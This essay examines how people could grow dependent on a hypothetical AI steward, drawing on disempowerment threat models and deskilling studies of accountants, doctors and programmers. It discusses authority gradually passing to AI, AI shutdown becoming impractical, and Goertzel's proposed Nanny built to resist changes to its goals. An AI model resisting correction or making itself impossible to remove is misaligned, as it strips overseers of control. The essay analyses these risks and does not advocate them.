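# How dependence on an AI steward could make ending its mandate unthinkable

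## An AI steward's mandate and how dependence could decide its renewal

An AI steward is an advanced AI system that governs on behalf of people, on terms they set. No such system exists yet. Proposals range from a machine that enforces a single treaty to one that does most of what a state now does. The steward's mandate is its grant of authority, which sets what it may do, for how long and on what conditions. A renewable mandate expires on a known date, when people vote, directly or through representatives, to renew it or let it lapse. The fallback is whatever would govern after a lapse, either human officials alone or human officials using other AI tools.

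It is easy to write an expiry date for an AI steward's mandate into a constitution, but harder to make sure people could live with a vote to end it. After ten or twenty years of good AI government, they may no longer have the trained staff, working institutions or knowledge to take over. Letting the mandate lapse would then look like a catastrophe to almost everyone, including people who never liked the steward, so the vote would still take place but its result would already be settled.

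Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, comes closest to formally specifying such a mandate. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) describes a "bounded superintelligent authority", a system with a defined role in government and far greater capabilities than any human institution. A constitution confines it to a stated domain, such as checking compliance with treaties, and national and local governments keep all the powers they have not handed over. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the system, and the arrangement is subject to "mandatory periodic reauthorization". Rost assumes that the system at least tries to fulfil its mandate, but still finds structural failures on four of six tests of good governance. Rost does not address how power would return to people if reauthorization were refused.

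One reason to give even a capable and well-meaning steward a fixed term is caution. Its designers may have got its goals slightly wrong, and an expiry date gives people an occasion to act on what they have learned since. The emergency that justified the steward may also pass. Rost adds reasons of principle from political philosophy. David Estlund holds that knowing best does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree under a ruler who could interfere with them at will, however kind that ruler is, unless they have effective control over the ruler. On the fiduciary view, a government is roughly a trustee for its people, and they must be able to revoke the arrangement. A permanent steward would fail both Pettit's test and the fiduciary one, while a renewable steward might pass them, provided that people can really decline to renew its term.

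Rost's historical model is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. In Rost's account, the office worked because the dictator's advantage over other Romans was limited and because he lived among people who could hold him to his promise. The short term surely mattered as well, because sixteen days was too little time for Romans to forget how to govern without a dictator.

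### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The idea of a temporary machine guardian is at least fifteen years old. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, worried that technology was increasing the destructive power of small groups faster than governments could monitor them. He also thought nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would reliably stay friendly. So Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a temporary guardian somewhat smarter than people, with worldwide surveillance and command of a large force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technologies while people worked out how to bring about a good "Singularity", the point at which AI far outstrips human intelligence and the future becomes very hard to predict.

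Goertzel gave this Nanny a list of built-in goals. It should strongly resist changing those goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence. It should avoid any act that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It should also help end disease and scarcity, and give up control of the world within 200 years, a number he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

The Nanny would hand that control to "a more intelligent AI", so people would not get it back, at least not directly. This fits poorly with the metaphor, which Goertzel says he chose with care, because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves. For him, growing up means learning how to create the right kind of Singularity. He says nothing about keeping people able to run the world in the meantime, such as by training officials, keeping human institutions in working order, or checking whether anyone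 could take over. The successor AI might not be ready either, because somebody would have to build and test it, and it is the sort of technology the Nanny is supposed to hold back.

Goertzel tells critics that if the hard problems remain unsolved after 200 years, one "obvious possibility" is to launch the Nanny again for a couple of hundred more, perhaps with a better condition for ceding control. This would renew its mandate because people are not ready. He expects people to spend the two centuries on research, so he would probably deny that they'd be less ready at the end than at the start, but nothing in his design guards against their becoming less ready. He replies "Oops" to the worry that someone might spot a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake.

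The abstract of the journal version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012), goes further and allows for a Nanny that forestalls the Singularity "eternally", so the guardian need not be temporary. Later discussion has mostly concerned safety. *Nanny AI*, an encyclopedia entry by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg on the forum LessWrong, reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making a Nanny safe would require solving most of the problems that stand in the way of a friendly superintelligence. They may well be right. But even if engineers solve those problems and the steward is perfectly safe, people could still find, when its term ends, that they can't do without it.

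### How dependence could build up

Suppose a country gives an AI steward a ten-year mandate over its rivers. The steward decides how much water each reservoir releases, settles claims between farms and cities, and forecasts floods.

At first, the engineers who used to do this work check the steward's decisions, but they find few mistakes and gradually stop. The water ministry has no reason to replace those who retire, students notice that there are no jobs, and universities drop the courses. An engineer who was 45 when the mandate began is 65 after two terms. This is deskilling, in which people lose a skill or never learn it because a machine or another party does the task. After twenty years, the people who never learned the job may be a larger part of the problem than those who lost the skill.

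The institutions change as well. The steward adjusts every gate minute by minute, so nobody updates the old manuals, which listed what a human operator should do at a given water level. It keeps records in a form that suits its own methods. Courts and local water boards hear fewer disputes and get less practice at deciding them. Meanwhile, farmers plant crops that need more water because the supply never fails, and towns spread onto land that used to flood. No human office ever managed a river that so much depended on, so even the old staff, brought back at full strength, would face a harder job than the one they left.

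By the end of the first term, the fallback is therefore worse than at the start, and letting the mandate lapse would do more damage. Voters consider the risk to the flood plain and renew the mandate. During the second term, the last experienced engineers retire and people build more houses by the river, which further strengthens the case for renewal.

People could become dependent on a steward that does what they ask and never lies to or threatens anyone. Grey and Segerie's survey *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists "enfeeblement" among the dangers that can arise without any single AI system behaving badly. Good performance may make the problem worse, because a steward that occasionally failed would give people a reason to stay in practice. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), which models how skills decay when people delegate to AI, concludes that perfect reliability leaves people most vulnerable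 in the long run. The model also implies that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover, but this result deserves little weight. It depends on the assumption that people with almost no skill left learn almost nothing, and the paper notes that current evidence supports its rates of decay but not its thresholds. A country with textbooks, foreign experts and a helpful steward to learn from would presumably recover much faster.

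The loop can break at several points. Engineers might keep practising out of professional pride, or because the law requires it. The fallback may also include other AI tools, and if those improve faster than human skills decline, a lapse in the mandate would become less harmful over time. Voters might accept some floods in order to govern themselves. There is no steward to observe, so the available evidence on whether these things would happen comes from people who lost the help of automation, states that gave core work away, and temporary rulers who were supposed to hand power back.

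### Three reasons to renew

A large majority for renewal would tell an observer very little, because people can vote the same way for quite different reasons.

People may renew the mandate because the steward governs better. The fair comparison is with officials who have stayed in practice, because harm done while officials relearn their jobs is a result of the changeover. If the steward would manage the rivers better than a fully staffed and experienced ministry, that is a good reason to keep it and has nothing to do with dependence. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which people hand over more and more decisions as AI gets smarter, until deciding for themselves only brings them worse outcomes. The paper treats this as a trap. But even someone who had kept every skill could be outclassed, so being outclassed is different from being out of practice.

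Voters may renew the mandate because of the transition cost, which is the one-off harm and expense of moving from the steward to the fallback. Examples include floods that inexperienced operators fail to prevent and the bill for rebuilding a ministry. Voters might prefer human government once it was running, yet be unwilling to go through the years of getting there. Some transition cost would exist on the first day of any mandate, but dependence makes it grow.

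Or voters may renew the mandate because nobody can picture an alternative. They can't weigh the harms of a lapse because they have no definite fallback to compare with renewal. No party has a plan with names and budgets, few people alive remember how the old ministry worked, and anyone choosing "let it lapse" on the ballot would have little idea what would follow.

To separate these, suppose that the changeover were free and instant, with practised officials already at their desks. Voters who would still choose the steward think it governs better. Voters who would now switch were keeping it to avoid the expense and disruption of a changeover. Voters who can't answer, because they have no idea what those officials would be doing, can't imagine government without the steward. A real electorate would contain all three groups, and many voters would belong to more than one.

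Dependence also makes it hard to tell whether the respectable reason for renewing the mandate holds. Rost makes this point using the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate if people do better by following it than by relying on their own judgement. To know whether they do, people have to compare the authority's record with a credible account of what would have happened without it. A nearby river managed by people would provide one. If every river in the world has a steward, voters can only guess, and the steward will be able to make the best-informed guess.

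Politicians can also come to depend on a steward for information. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares AI in government with the secretariats of old empires, which decided what the emperor read and drafted what he signed. The emperor keeps his throne, but effective control passes to the secretariat without a coup. Even if a steward doesn't slant its reports, ministers who have only ever seen the country through its summaries will find it hard to describe a government that works without them.

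### Who has argued something similar

The best-known argument related to the dependence argument comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which observes that states serve their people partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers who will follow orders, and officials to apply the law, and any of these people can delay or refuse. Oil-rich states that live on exports instead of taxes already need their people less, and so can be less responsive to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI could remove the need almost entirely by producing most of the taxable wealth, automating police and armies, and drafting and interpreting the law.

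Elections might continue through all of this. Politicians would still formally decide, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the existing law is. The process does not require machines to coordinate a grab for power. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop investing in a skill once they expect a machine to take over the task, even before the machine is good enough. If that is right, the universities in the river example would start closing their courses when parliament began to debate the mandate, and readiness would already be declining when the steward took office.

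In their account, institutions drift away from human interests because competition rewards those that stop relying on people soonest. A steward under a mandate might face no competitors and never drift, but people could still lose the power to end the arrangement after being well served for decades. The steward's mandate also has a fixed date on which everybody is asked whether to renew it, and their account includes no such date.

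*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment bring in society but say too little about how it works. The same criticism applies to the dependence loop. Saying that "people stop practising" and "voters renew" leaves out what ministries, professions and parties would have to do for this to happen, and some of them might act differently.

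*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, comes closer to the mechanism itself. It describes what it calls irreversible entanglement, in which essential infrastructure and markets rely on AI so heavily that removing it would risk collapse, while "people lose the skills needed to reassert command". Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense disruption, and they expect shutting off AI to become increasingly disruptive. In their account, authority passes to the machines through a series of small decisions, each sensible when someone makes it. Here too, though, rivalry drives the process, because firms and armies that refuse AI lose to those that don't. Since the paper is about a gradual transfer of authority that nobody authorised, it doesn't address what happens when a legal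 term runs out.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study of how AI could lead to catastrophe, contains the scenario closest to a renewal vote. To show why an off switch may not be enough, it describes an organisation that has the legal authority and physical access to stop an AI system but finds it harder and harder to do so because it has no workable alternative. Its test is whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", whatever right of withdrawal exists on paper. The paper is also more careful than most about the limits of this argument. Independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested changeover procedures can all make stopping easier. By the paper's definitions, dependence alone is not permanent disempowerment, which also requires that every realistic way back has gone. A country that renews out of dependence has therefore not necessarily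 lost its freedom for good, though regaining it may take a generation of training that the country must be willing to begin.

### The objection from harmless dependence

People already depend on many things they could not replace. Hardly anyone who drinks tap water could purify a city's supply, and few patients could do their own surgery. Most people regard this as civilisation rather than captivity. Hendrycks and colleagues use the power grid as a warning, but it can equally be a reassuring example, since almost nobody wants to switch it off. Dependence on a steward that works might be no different.

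This argument has merit. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), a paper on how working with AI changes people, acknowledges that handing tasks to AI can improve performance and that repeated dependence need not be harmful. It favors a sensible distribution of abilities between people and machines over maximum human independence. Citizens knowing less about reservoirs than their grandparents did would not, by itself, be a serious reason to worry about AI stewards.

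A renewable mandate differs from the electricity grid because it is justified by people's ability to refuse it. Nobody votes every ten years on whether to keep electricity, or justifies the grid by saying that people could turn it down. The people who set up the mandate gave the steward a term rather than permanent power because they wanted to be able to refuse it later, whether out of caution or because they think that rulers must be removable. If people can no longer use that refusal, those reasons no longer support the mandate, even if the steward is still doing excellent work. Rost makes the same point about overrides in general, arguing that having one on paper is not enough without the practical capacity to use it.

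The everyday examples also involve less dependence than they seem to. A patient can't perform the operation, but can change surgeons, sue, or read what other surgeons say. A city can dismiss the company that runs its waterworks and hire another. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) draws a parallel with representative democracy, where citizens hand lawmaking to representatives but remain in charge as long as they can understand, criticise and replace them, with the help of journalists, courts and an opposition. If citizens lose all of those abilities, they have a democracy in name only. When only the AI steward has the skill to govern, there is no rival firm or opposition to replace it.

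Someone could accept all this and conclude that the renewal vote should be abolished. On this view, if the steward is good and people can't replace it, they should say so openly and make its mandate permanent. This position is consistent, and the dependence argument doesn't refute it. The argument applies to people who want the steward and also want to keep the right to end its mandate.

They need less than full independence. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* calls reliance "governable dependence" when people can observe it and it preserves the particular abilities they still need to contest, supervise and recover. For the rivers, that might mean a few hundred trained operators, records that a person can read, and some practice at running the gates by hand. The operators could be less capable than the steward, but they would have to be good enough to make the first years after the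 mandate lapsed bad but bearable, because voters who expect the towns on the flood plain to flood will renew it every time.

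## Finnish accountants after their software was withdrawn

Organisations rarely let researchers watch what happens after they stop using software that their staff have come to trust, but a Finnish company of almost 1,000 people did. The company kept accounts for other businesses, and its accountants had relied for years on a program that tracked the value of clients' buildings, vehicles and machines. When the management dropped the program in 2015 and expected them to do the work largely by hand, the accountants found that they no longer could.

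*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) expanded on it. The researchers found the case by accident. Penttinen later told a journalist that someone at the company had mentioned the missing program in passing (Athow, 2025, *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI*).

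The evidence is thin. The 2018 study draws on 18 interviews, and only three interviewees had worked with both the old program and its replacement. The 2023 paper draws on 25 interviews, but only four interviewees had lost skills themselves. Nobody tested the accountants before or after, so the evidence of what they could once do relies on memory. The researchers also pursued the case because skills had disappeared, so the case can't show how often this happens, and the 2018 study cites research on other business software that found no such loss. Still, the accountants' stories agree with one another, and faulty memory can't easily explain the errors that clients and the tax office found.

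### What the program did

A company that buys a factory records the cost over many years, which accountants call depreciation. Finnish companies calculate it twice because their accounts and tax returns follow different rules.

Suppose a factory costs €1 million and the company plans to write it off evenly over 25 years, or €40,000 a year. Tax law allows the company to deduct 7% of the remaining value each year, which is €70,000 in the first year. Somebody has to record the €30,000 difference, add to it until the ninth year, and then start reducing it, because the tax figure falls below €40,000 that year. The Finnish Tax Administration's *62 Itemization of Reserves, Revaluations, and Depreciation of Fixed Assets 2026* (2026) has separate lines for the two amounts and for changes in the difference for each class of asset. If the company leaves some depreciation unused for tax, it must fill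 in a second form.

Some of the firm's clients were energy companies with many assets. A small mismatch could grow for years and become hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn this work mostly by doing it.

The accountants only had to enter each asset's price and depreciation method into the program. It calculated the figures for the accounts and for the tax return, kept track of the difference, and produced a completed copy of the tax form. Rinta-Kahila (2024) points out in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the program followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. According to the 2018 study, the firm used it for over a decade, but the 2023 paper gives the dates as 2008 to 2015.

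### Why the accountants stopped paying attention

The program almost never made a mistake, and neither auditors nor the tax office complained about its reports. When the tax office asked about an unusual item, the program's output usually contained an answer, and one accountant said she pasted it into her reply. The accountants gradually stopped checking reports before sending them, although they were still legally responsible for what the reports said. One told the researchers that there had been no danger, because the program worked.

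Training came to seem pointless for a similar reason. Finnish tax rules change often, and the vendor updated the program whenever they did. The accountants went to seminars about the new rules but felt that these had more to do with the software than with them, and one recalled that she often stopped listening. Their inattention was understandable, because they were busy and knowing the new rules would hardly have changed the reports they sent.

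The firm had taken precautions. It chose one accountant as the program's "key user", who attended outside courses and taught the others. The program also had a help function that explained how it calculated its figures. But the other accountants rarely opened the help function, and the firm only encouraged them to take outside training and never tested what they knew.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest in the 2023 paper that the explanations may even have increased reliance on the program by reassuring people that they could look things up if they had to. A transparent AI steward might therefore fail to keep its people competent, since it could explain every decision it made and still leave nobody able to make those decisions.

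### The feedback loops

The 2023 paper explains the loss of skills with a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden". People relieve a symptom with a quick fix, and the fix makes them less able to deal with the cause. For example, someone who is always tired can drink coffee and put off changing the habits that make them tired.

At the firm, the symptom was the tedium of accounting for fixed assets. The accountants could reduce it slowly, by doing the work carefully until practice made it easier, or immediately, by handing the work to the program.

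Relying on the program set off two loops that fed themselves:

- **Among the accountants**, reliance on a program that never seemed to fail led to complacency. They paid less attention to what it was doing, let their knowledge go out of date and stopped checking its results. As their skills declined, doing the task by hand would have become harder, which gave them more reason to rely on the program.
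- **Among the managers**, the loop began with better results. The program freed staff for other work, so the department did well, and its managers saw no need to enforce the training they had arranged. The accountants' skills declined further, and the firm relied on the program even more.

With an AI steward, the managers' loop is the more worrying one. A law could require officials to stay in practice, but politicians would have to enforce it in years when everything was going well. The 2023 paper does allow for outside pressure. Hospitals, for instance, may keep up their training because the public and the medical profession demand it, even if managers have become complacent.

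The loops are a diagram based on interviews and contain no numbers, so they can't show how fast skills decline or how much training would stop it. The researchers presented the model to four practitioners at two other accounting companies, who found it convincing, but this is a weak test.

The economic model in *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) supports part of this account. In the model, a firm decides how far to involve its workers in a task that AI does better. Involving them reduces output now but builds skills that the firm will need if the AI can't do the job. When workers can't move to another employer, the need for these backup skills is the firm's only reason to involve them, and that reason weakens as the AI becomes more reliable. The model also implies that firms may involve workers most when the AI is moderately reliable, because people learn best from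 a system that mostly works but sometimes fails.

Managers withdrew the accounting program even though it had not failed, and nobody could have judged the chance of that from how well it worked. A firm that trains people only for breakdowns will have too few ready if someone decides to stop using the software. A steward's mandate has a known expiry date, so its reliability doesn't justify letting the fallback decay.

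### What came to light after the withdrawal

The managers wanted a single system for all the firm's accounting, but the one they chose had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to use spreadsheets. According to Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*, Rinta-Kahila said that the firm expected fixed-asset accountants to be able to do fixed-asset accounting. Although this was a reasonable assumption, the accountants were unable to do the work.

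Before the changeover, the accountants requested features for the new system, and the firm ignored some of these requests. The accountants also could not list everything they needed, because they did not know everything the old program did. One function left out as a "luxury feature" had allocated depreciation differences, such as the €30,000 in the factory example. Nobody realised that this now had to be done by hand, so the differences went unallocated for two years.

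The errors surfaced when clients and the tax office asked why balance sheets did not match. One client wanted to know how it could trust the firm's figures. By then the key user, who disliked the decision to drop the program, had left, and so had much of the firm's remaining expertise. The firm had to hire consultants from the program's vendor to trace the differences and correct the tax reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

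Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call what happened latent deskilling, a loss of skill that nobody notices while the automation keeps working. Normally an accountant who forgets the rules sends out bad reports, and someone complains. With the program running, the reports stayed good no matter how little the accountants knew. Studies of doctors have since measured a loss of skill directly, but at the Finnish firm the loss couldn't be measured until the program was gone.

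In a laboratory experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was unavailable, and predictions based on their assisted results overestimated how well they would do alone. This suggests that officials' results under a steward would be a poor guide to how they would manage without it, though logic puzzles are very different from tax law, and people who ask for help may differ from those who don't.

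The forgotten function is also relevant to whether voters could imagine an alternative to the steward. Even after using the program for years, these accountants could not describe what a replacement would have to do. Officials planning a fallback for an entire government would face the same difficulty on a much larger scale, and they might overlook functions that keep people alive.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

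The damage differed between two of the accountants, whom the 2023 paper calls Sue and Amy. Sue had been at the firm for 15 years and knew how to account for fixed assets before the program arrived, but she had forgotten much of it. Amy joined at about the time the firm introduced the program and had never done the work without it. She told the researchers that it would be good to understand the basics, but that nobody really gets to the bottom of a task that is already automated.

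While the program was running, neither Sue's forgetting nor Amy's lack of training affected their reports. Afterwards, Sue could relearn what she had forgotten, but Amy had to learn the work for the first time. The firm was fortunate to have Sue, as well as a team leader and a head of department who understood the work. Seven to ten years is short enough for a firm to still have such people, but in the river example the last people like Sue retire during the steward's second term.

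### How the firm recovered

The accountants began by reading the law, the professional literature and the old program's manual. They could still open the program to look at past clients' records, so they copied its tax forms into spreadsheets and tried to work out how it had reached each figure. This solved some of the simpler cases. They also asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the tax rules.

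The firm ran workshops on example cases and sent its accountants on courses at the chamber of commerce. This time attendance was compulsory. The accountants wrote manuals as they learned, so that their knowledge would not depend on one person again. The firm kept buying advice on the hardest cases from the vendor whose software it had just dropped. The accountants' skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the withdrawal, though the team leader remembered the period as excruciating. Sue now spent most of her time on fixed assets, which had once been a small part of her job, and she did not welcome the change.

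*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), a paper on what AI systems leave behind when organisations withdraw them, cites the case as evidence that removing a system does not bring back the human abilities it displaced. That is true, but the accountants did regain many of those abilities by working at it. They could do so because the knowledge had survived in courses, in old records and in other people's memories. A steward that ran a country's public services for decades might leave fewer of these sources intact.

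The help that the vendor's consultants gave the accountants is more encouraging. A steward whose mandate had ended could likewise be kept running, without authority, to teach its successors. According to the 2023 paper, though, a supplier gains bargaining power over customers who have lost their own skills. Officials who could not check the former steward's advice would have little choice but to follow it.

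### The manager's mixed verdict

The accountants pleaded with the firm's managers to build the missing functions into the new system. The managers refused at first because they thought accountants should have these skills themselves. If the staff had voted, they would almost certainly have brought the old program back. The managers had been able to withdraw it partly because they did not know how much the firm depended on it.

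The case is good evidence that people can lose the ability to replace a trusted system, but it complicates the argument about renewal because the accountants' dependence did not stop the withdrawal. The managers who made the decision could not see that dependence. A public debate before a vote on renewing an AI steward's mandate would probably expose at least some of it. Voters would then be less likely than the managers were to end the arrangement without realizing how much they relied on it, and more likely to be afraid of ending it.

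The accountants' team leader was deeply frustrated that the firm had dropped the program without an equivalent replacement. Yet he also called the change a "good return to the roots", because his staff understood the work again and could notice when a figure looked wrong. He still favored automation because, he said, profit margins in the business were so thin. Rinta-Kahila reports that he considered the software highly beneficial and blamed the trouble on complacency.

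His opinion deserves some weight because his team had relearned the work by then, so he could compare both ways of doing it. He would have kept the program even if the changeover had caused no trouble, so dependence can't be his whole reason. The firm later tried to automate the repetitive parts of the work in its new system, but expected each team to know how to do the rest.

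## Doctors, programmers and pilots working without automation

Researchers have measured unaided work more directly among doctors, programmers and airline pilots than among the Finnish accountants. Programmers who let AI do a new task for them clearly learned less about it. It is much less certain that experienced doctors lose what they already know.

### Polish doctors before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. Some clinics now use AI to mark possible growths on the video.

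Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The clinics belonged to a trial in which the AI was on for some dates and off for others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the AI arrived, when the doctors were getting used to it.

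The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the AI arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

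The study is observational, so other changes around the same time could explain the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, against 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The rate fell most at the clinic where it had been highest, at 39.7%, and an unusually high rate tends to fall back towards the average anyway. The rate also fell by 15.1 percentage points among the five female doctors but only 2.9 among the 14 male doctors, and nobody has explained the difference.

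The results with the AI switched on are another reason for caution. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, which is lower than their unaided rate before the AI arrived, although the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whom it had already made worse. But perhaps the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find, which would explain part of the six-point drop in the unaided rate.

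Three months is also very little time for someone with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI helped them. Doctors who have only stopped looking hard can recover as soon as they start paying attention, so they are better off than doctors who no longer know what to look for.

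### Norwegian and Japanese doctors

A Norwegian trial offers some support for this more hopeful reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori also worked on the Polish study. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This measure needs no laboratory test, but it is less well validated than the adenoma rate.

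The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of patients before they used AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after they lost it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group did significantly worse at the end than at the beginning.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up completely. Deskilling may therefore wear off once the AI is gone. Ending a steward's mandate would be more like the Norwegian case, since officials would know they had no backup.

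The trial could still have missed a loss. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and that group had well over a year of ordinary practice in which to improve. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a modest decline, but hardly with one as large as the Polish estimate. The AI never improved these doctors' results, and some doctors found its alerts irritating. People have little reason to depend on a tool that doesn't help them, so the trial was a fairly weak test of whether dependence erodes skill.

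An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a Japanese study of more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years at a single centre. The doctors' unaided detection of adenomas did not decline after the centre introduced AI, and those who were already good at finding them got better. The research team included developers of the AI system. Pedersen and colleagues add that three years is long enough for ordinary learning to hide a loss of skill.

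Together, the three studies suggest that a temporary lapse in attention is more likely than a lasting loss of skill. Their relevance to an AI steward is limited, though, because all these doctors still held the instrument, watched the screen and decided what to remove. The AI only highlighted spots for them to check. An official whose work a steward had taken over would not get that daily practice.

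### Programmers who let AI write the code

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomized trial with 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio. Trio is a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. Each programmer had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could consult an AI assistant that would write the full solution if asked. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

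The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the gap is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

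The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI made more errors themselves, typically three, compared with one for those using AI, and had to work out what had gone wrong. Finding errors is also the skill people most need to check an AI's work.

The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used it.

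| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
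| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The people who used AI to understand the task did about as well as those who had no AI. But these groups are tiny and nobody was assigned to them, so the programmers who asked good questions may have been better learners to begin with. The experiment also took little more than an hour, and the participants didn't need Trio for their jobs, so the results may be a poor guide to what people know after a year.

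Shen and Tamkin had trouble getting people to work without AI. In their first trial run, 35% of the participants told not to use it did so anyway, and in the second, after a sterner warning, about 25% still did. They eventually changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. A law requiring officials to practise without their steward might need similar policing.

Later experiments with students found much the same pattern. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI earned higher marks for their code than students without it (89% against 69%), but scored lower on a quiz about that code straight afterwards (41% against 53%). Twelve of the 29 students with AI could not recall any line they had handed in, compared with one of the 26 others.

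In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a simple game with either a coding agent, which edited their files directly, or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent built better games but understood their own code much less well. When all the students then had to add features without the agent, those who had used it did only slightly better, and only because they started with a more complete game.

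The students who used the agent reported that they understood less, yet they preferred it because it was quick and easy. If voters are similar, telling them that a steward is making their officials less capable may not dissuade them from renewing its mandate. However, the students were working for extra credit and would never have to maintain the game, so they had less reason to care than voters would.

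Using AI may also make people less persistent. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 667 people solved fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant for the first 11. When the researchers took the assistant away, those who had used it did worse on the remaining three problems and gave up more readily. This could make recovery harder, since it took the Finnish accountants about two years of tedious work.

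### When AI helps people learn

Not every trial finds that AI harms learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although a gap that small could be due to chance. Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other studies of AI and learning and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, which is a decent size for education research.

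Most of their students used AI as a tutor and asked it to explain things, but about 9% of the AI users had it do the work. Those students handed in excellent essays, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than those of students who had never had AI. These students, too, chose how to use AI, so better evidence comes from experiments that steer people towards using it as a tutor, for example by making it give hints instead of answers. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, and the steering raised later test scores in four.

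One of the six involved about a thousand high-school mathematics students. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), students who had an ordinary version of GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it. Students whose version gave hints did better on the exam than those with the ordinary version. The two versions used the same model with different instructions, so an AI steward could presumably teach trainee officials by giving hints too.

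Officials might not use the steward as a tutor. Contractor and Reyes told their students to learn a subject, and both groups spent the same amount of time on it. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to finish as quickly as they could. An official who has to manage a river and can get the answer from a steward is in much the same position as the programmers, unless somebody sets aside time for learning.

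### Losing a skill and never forming it

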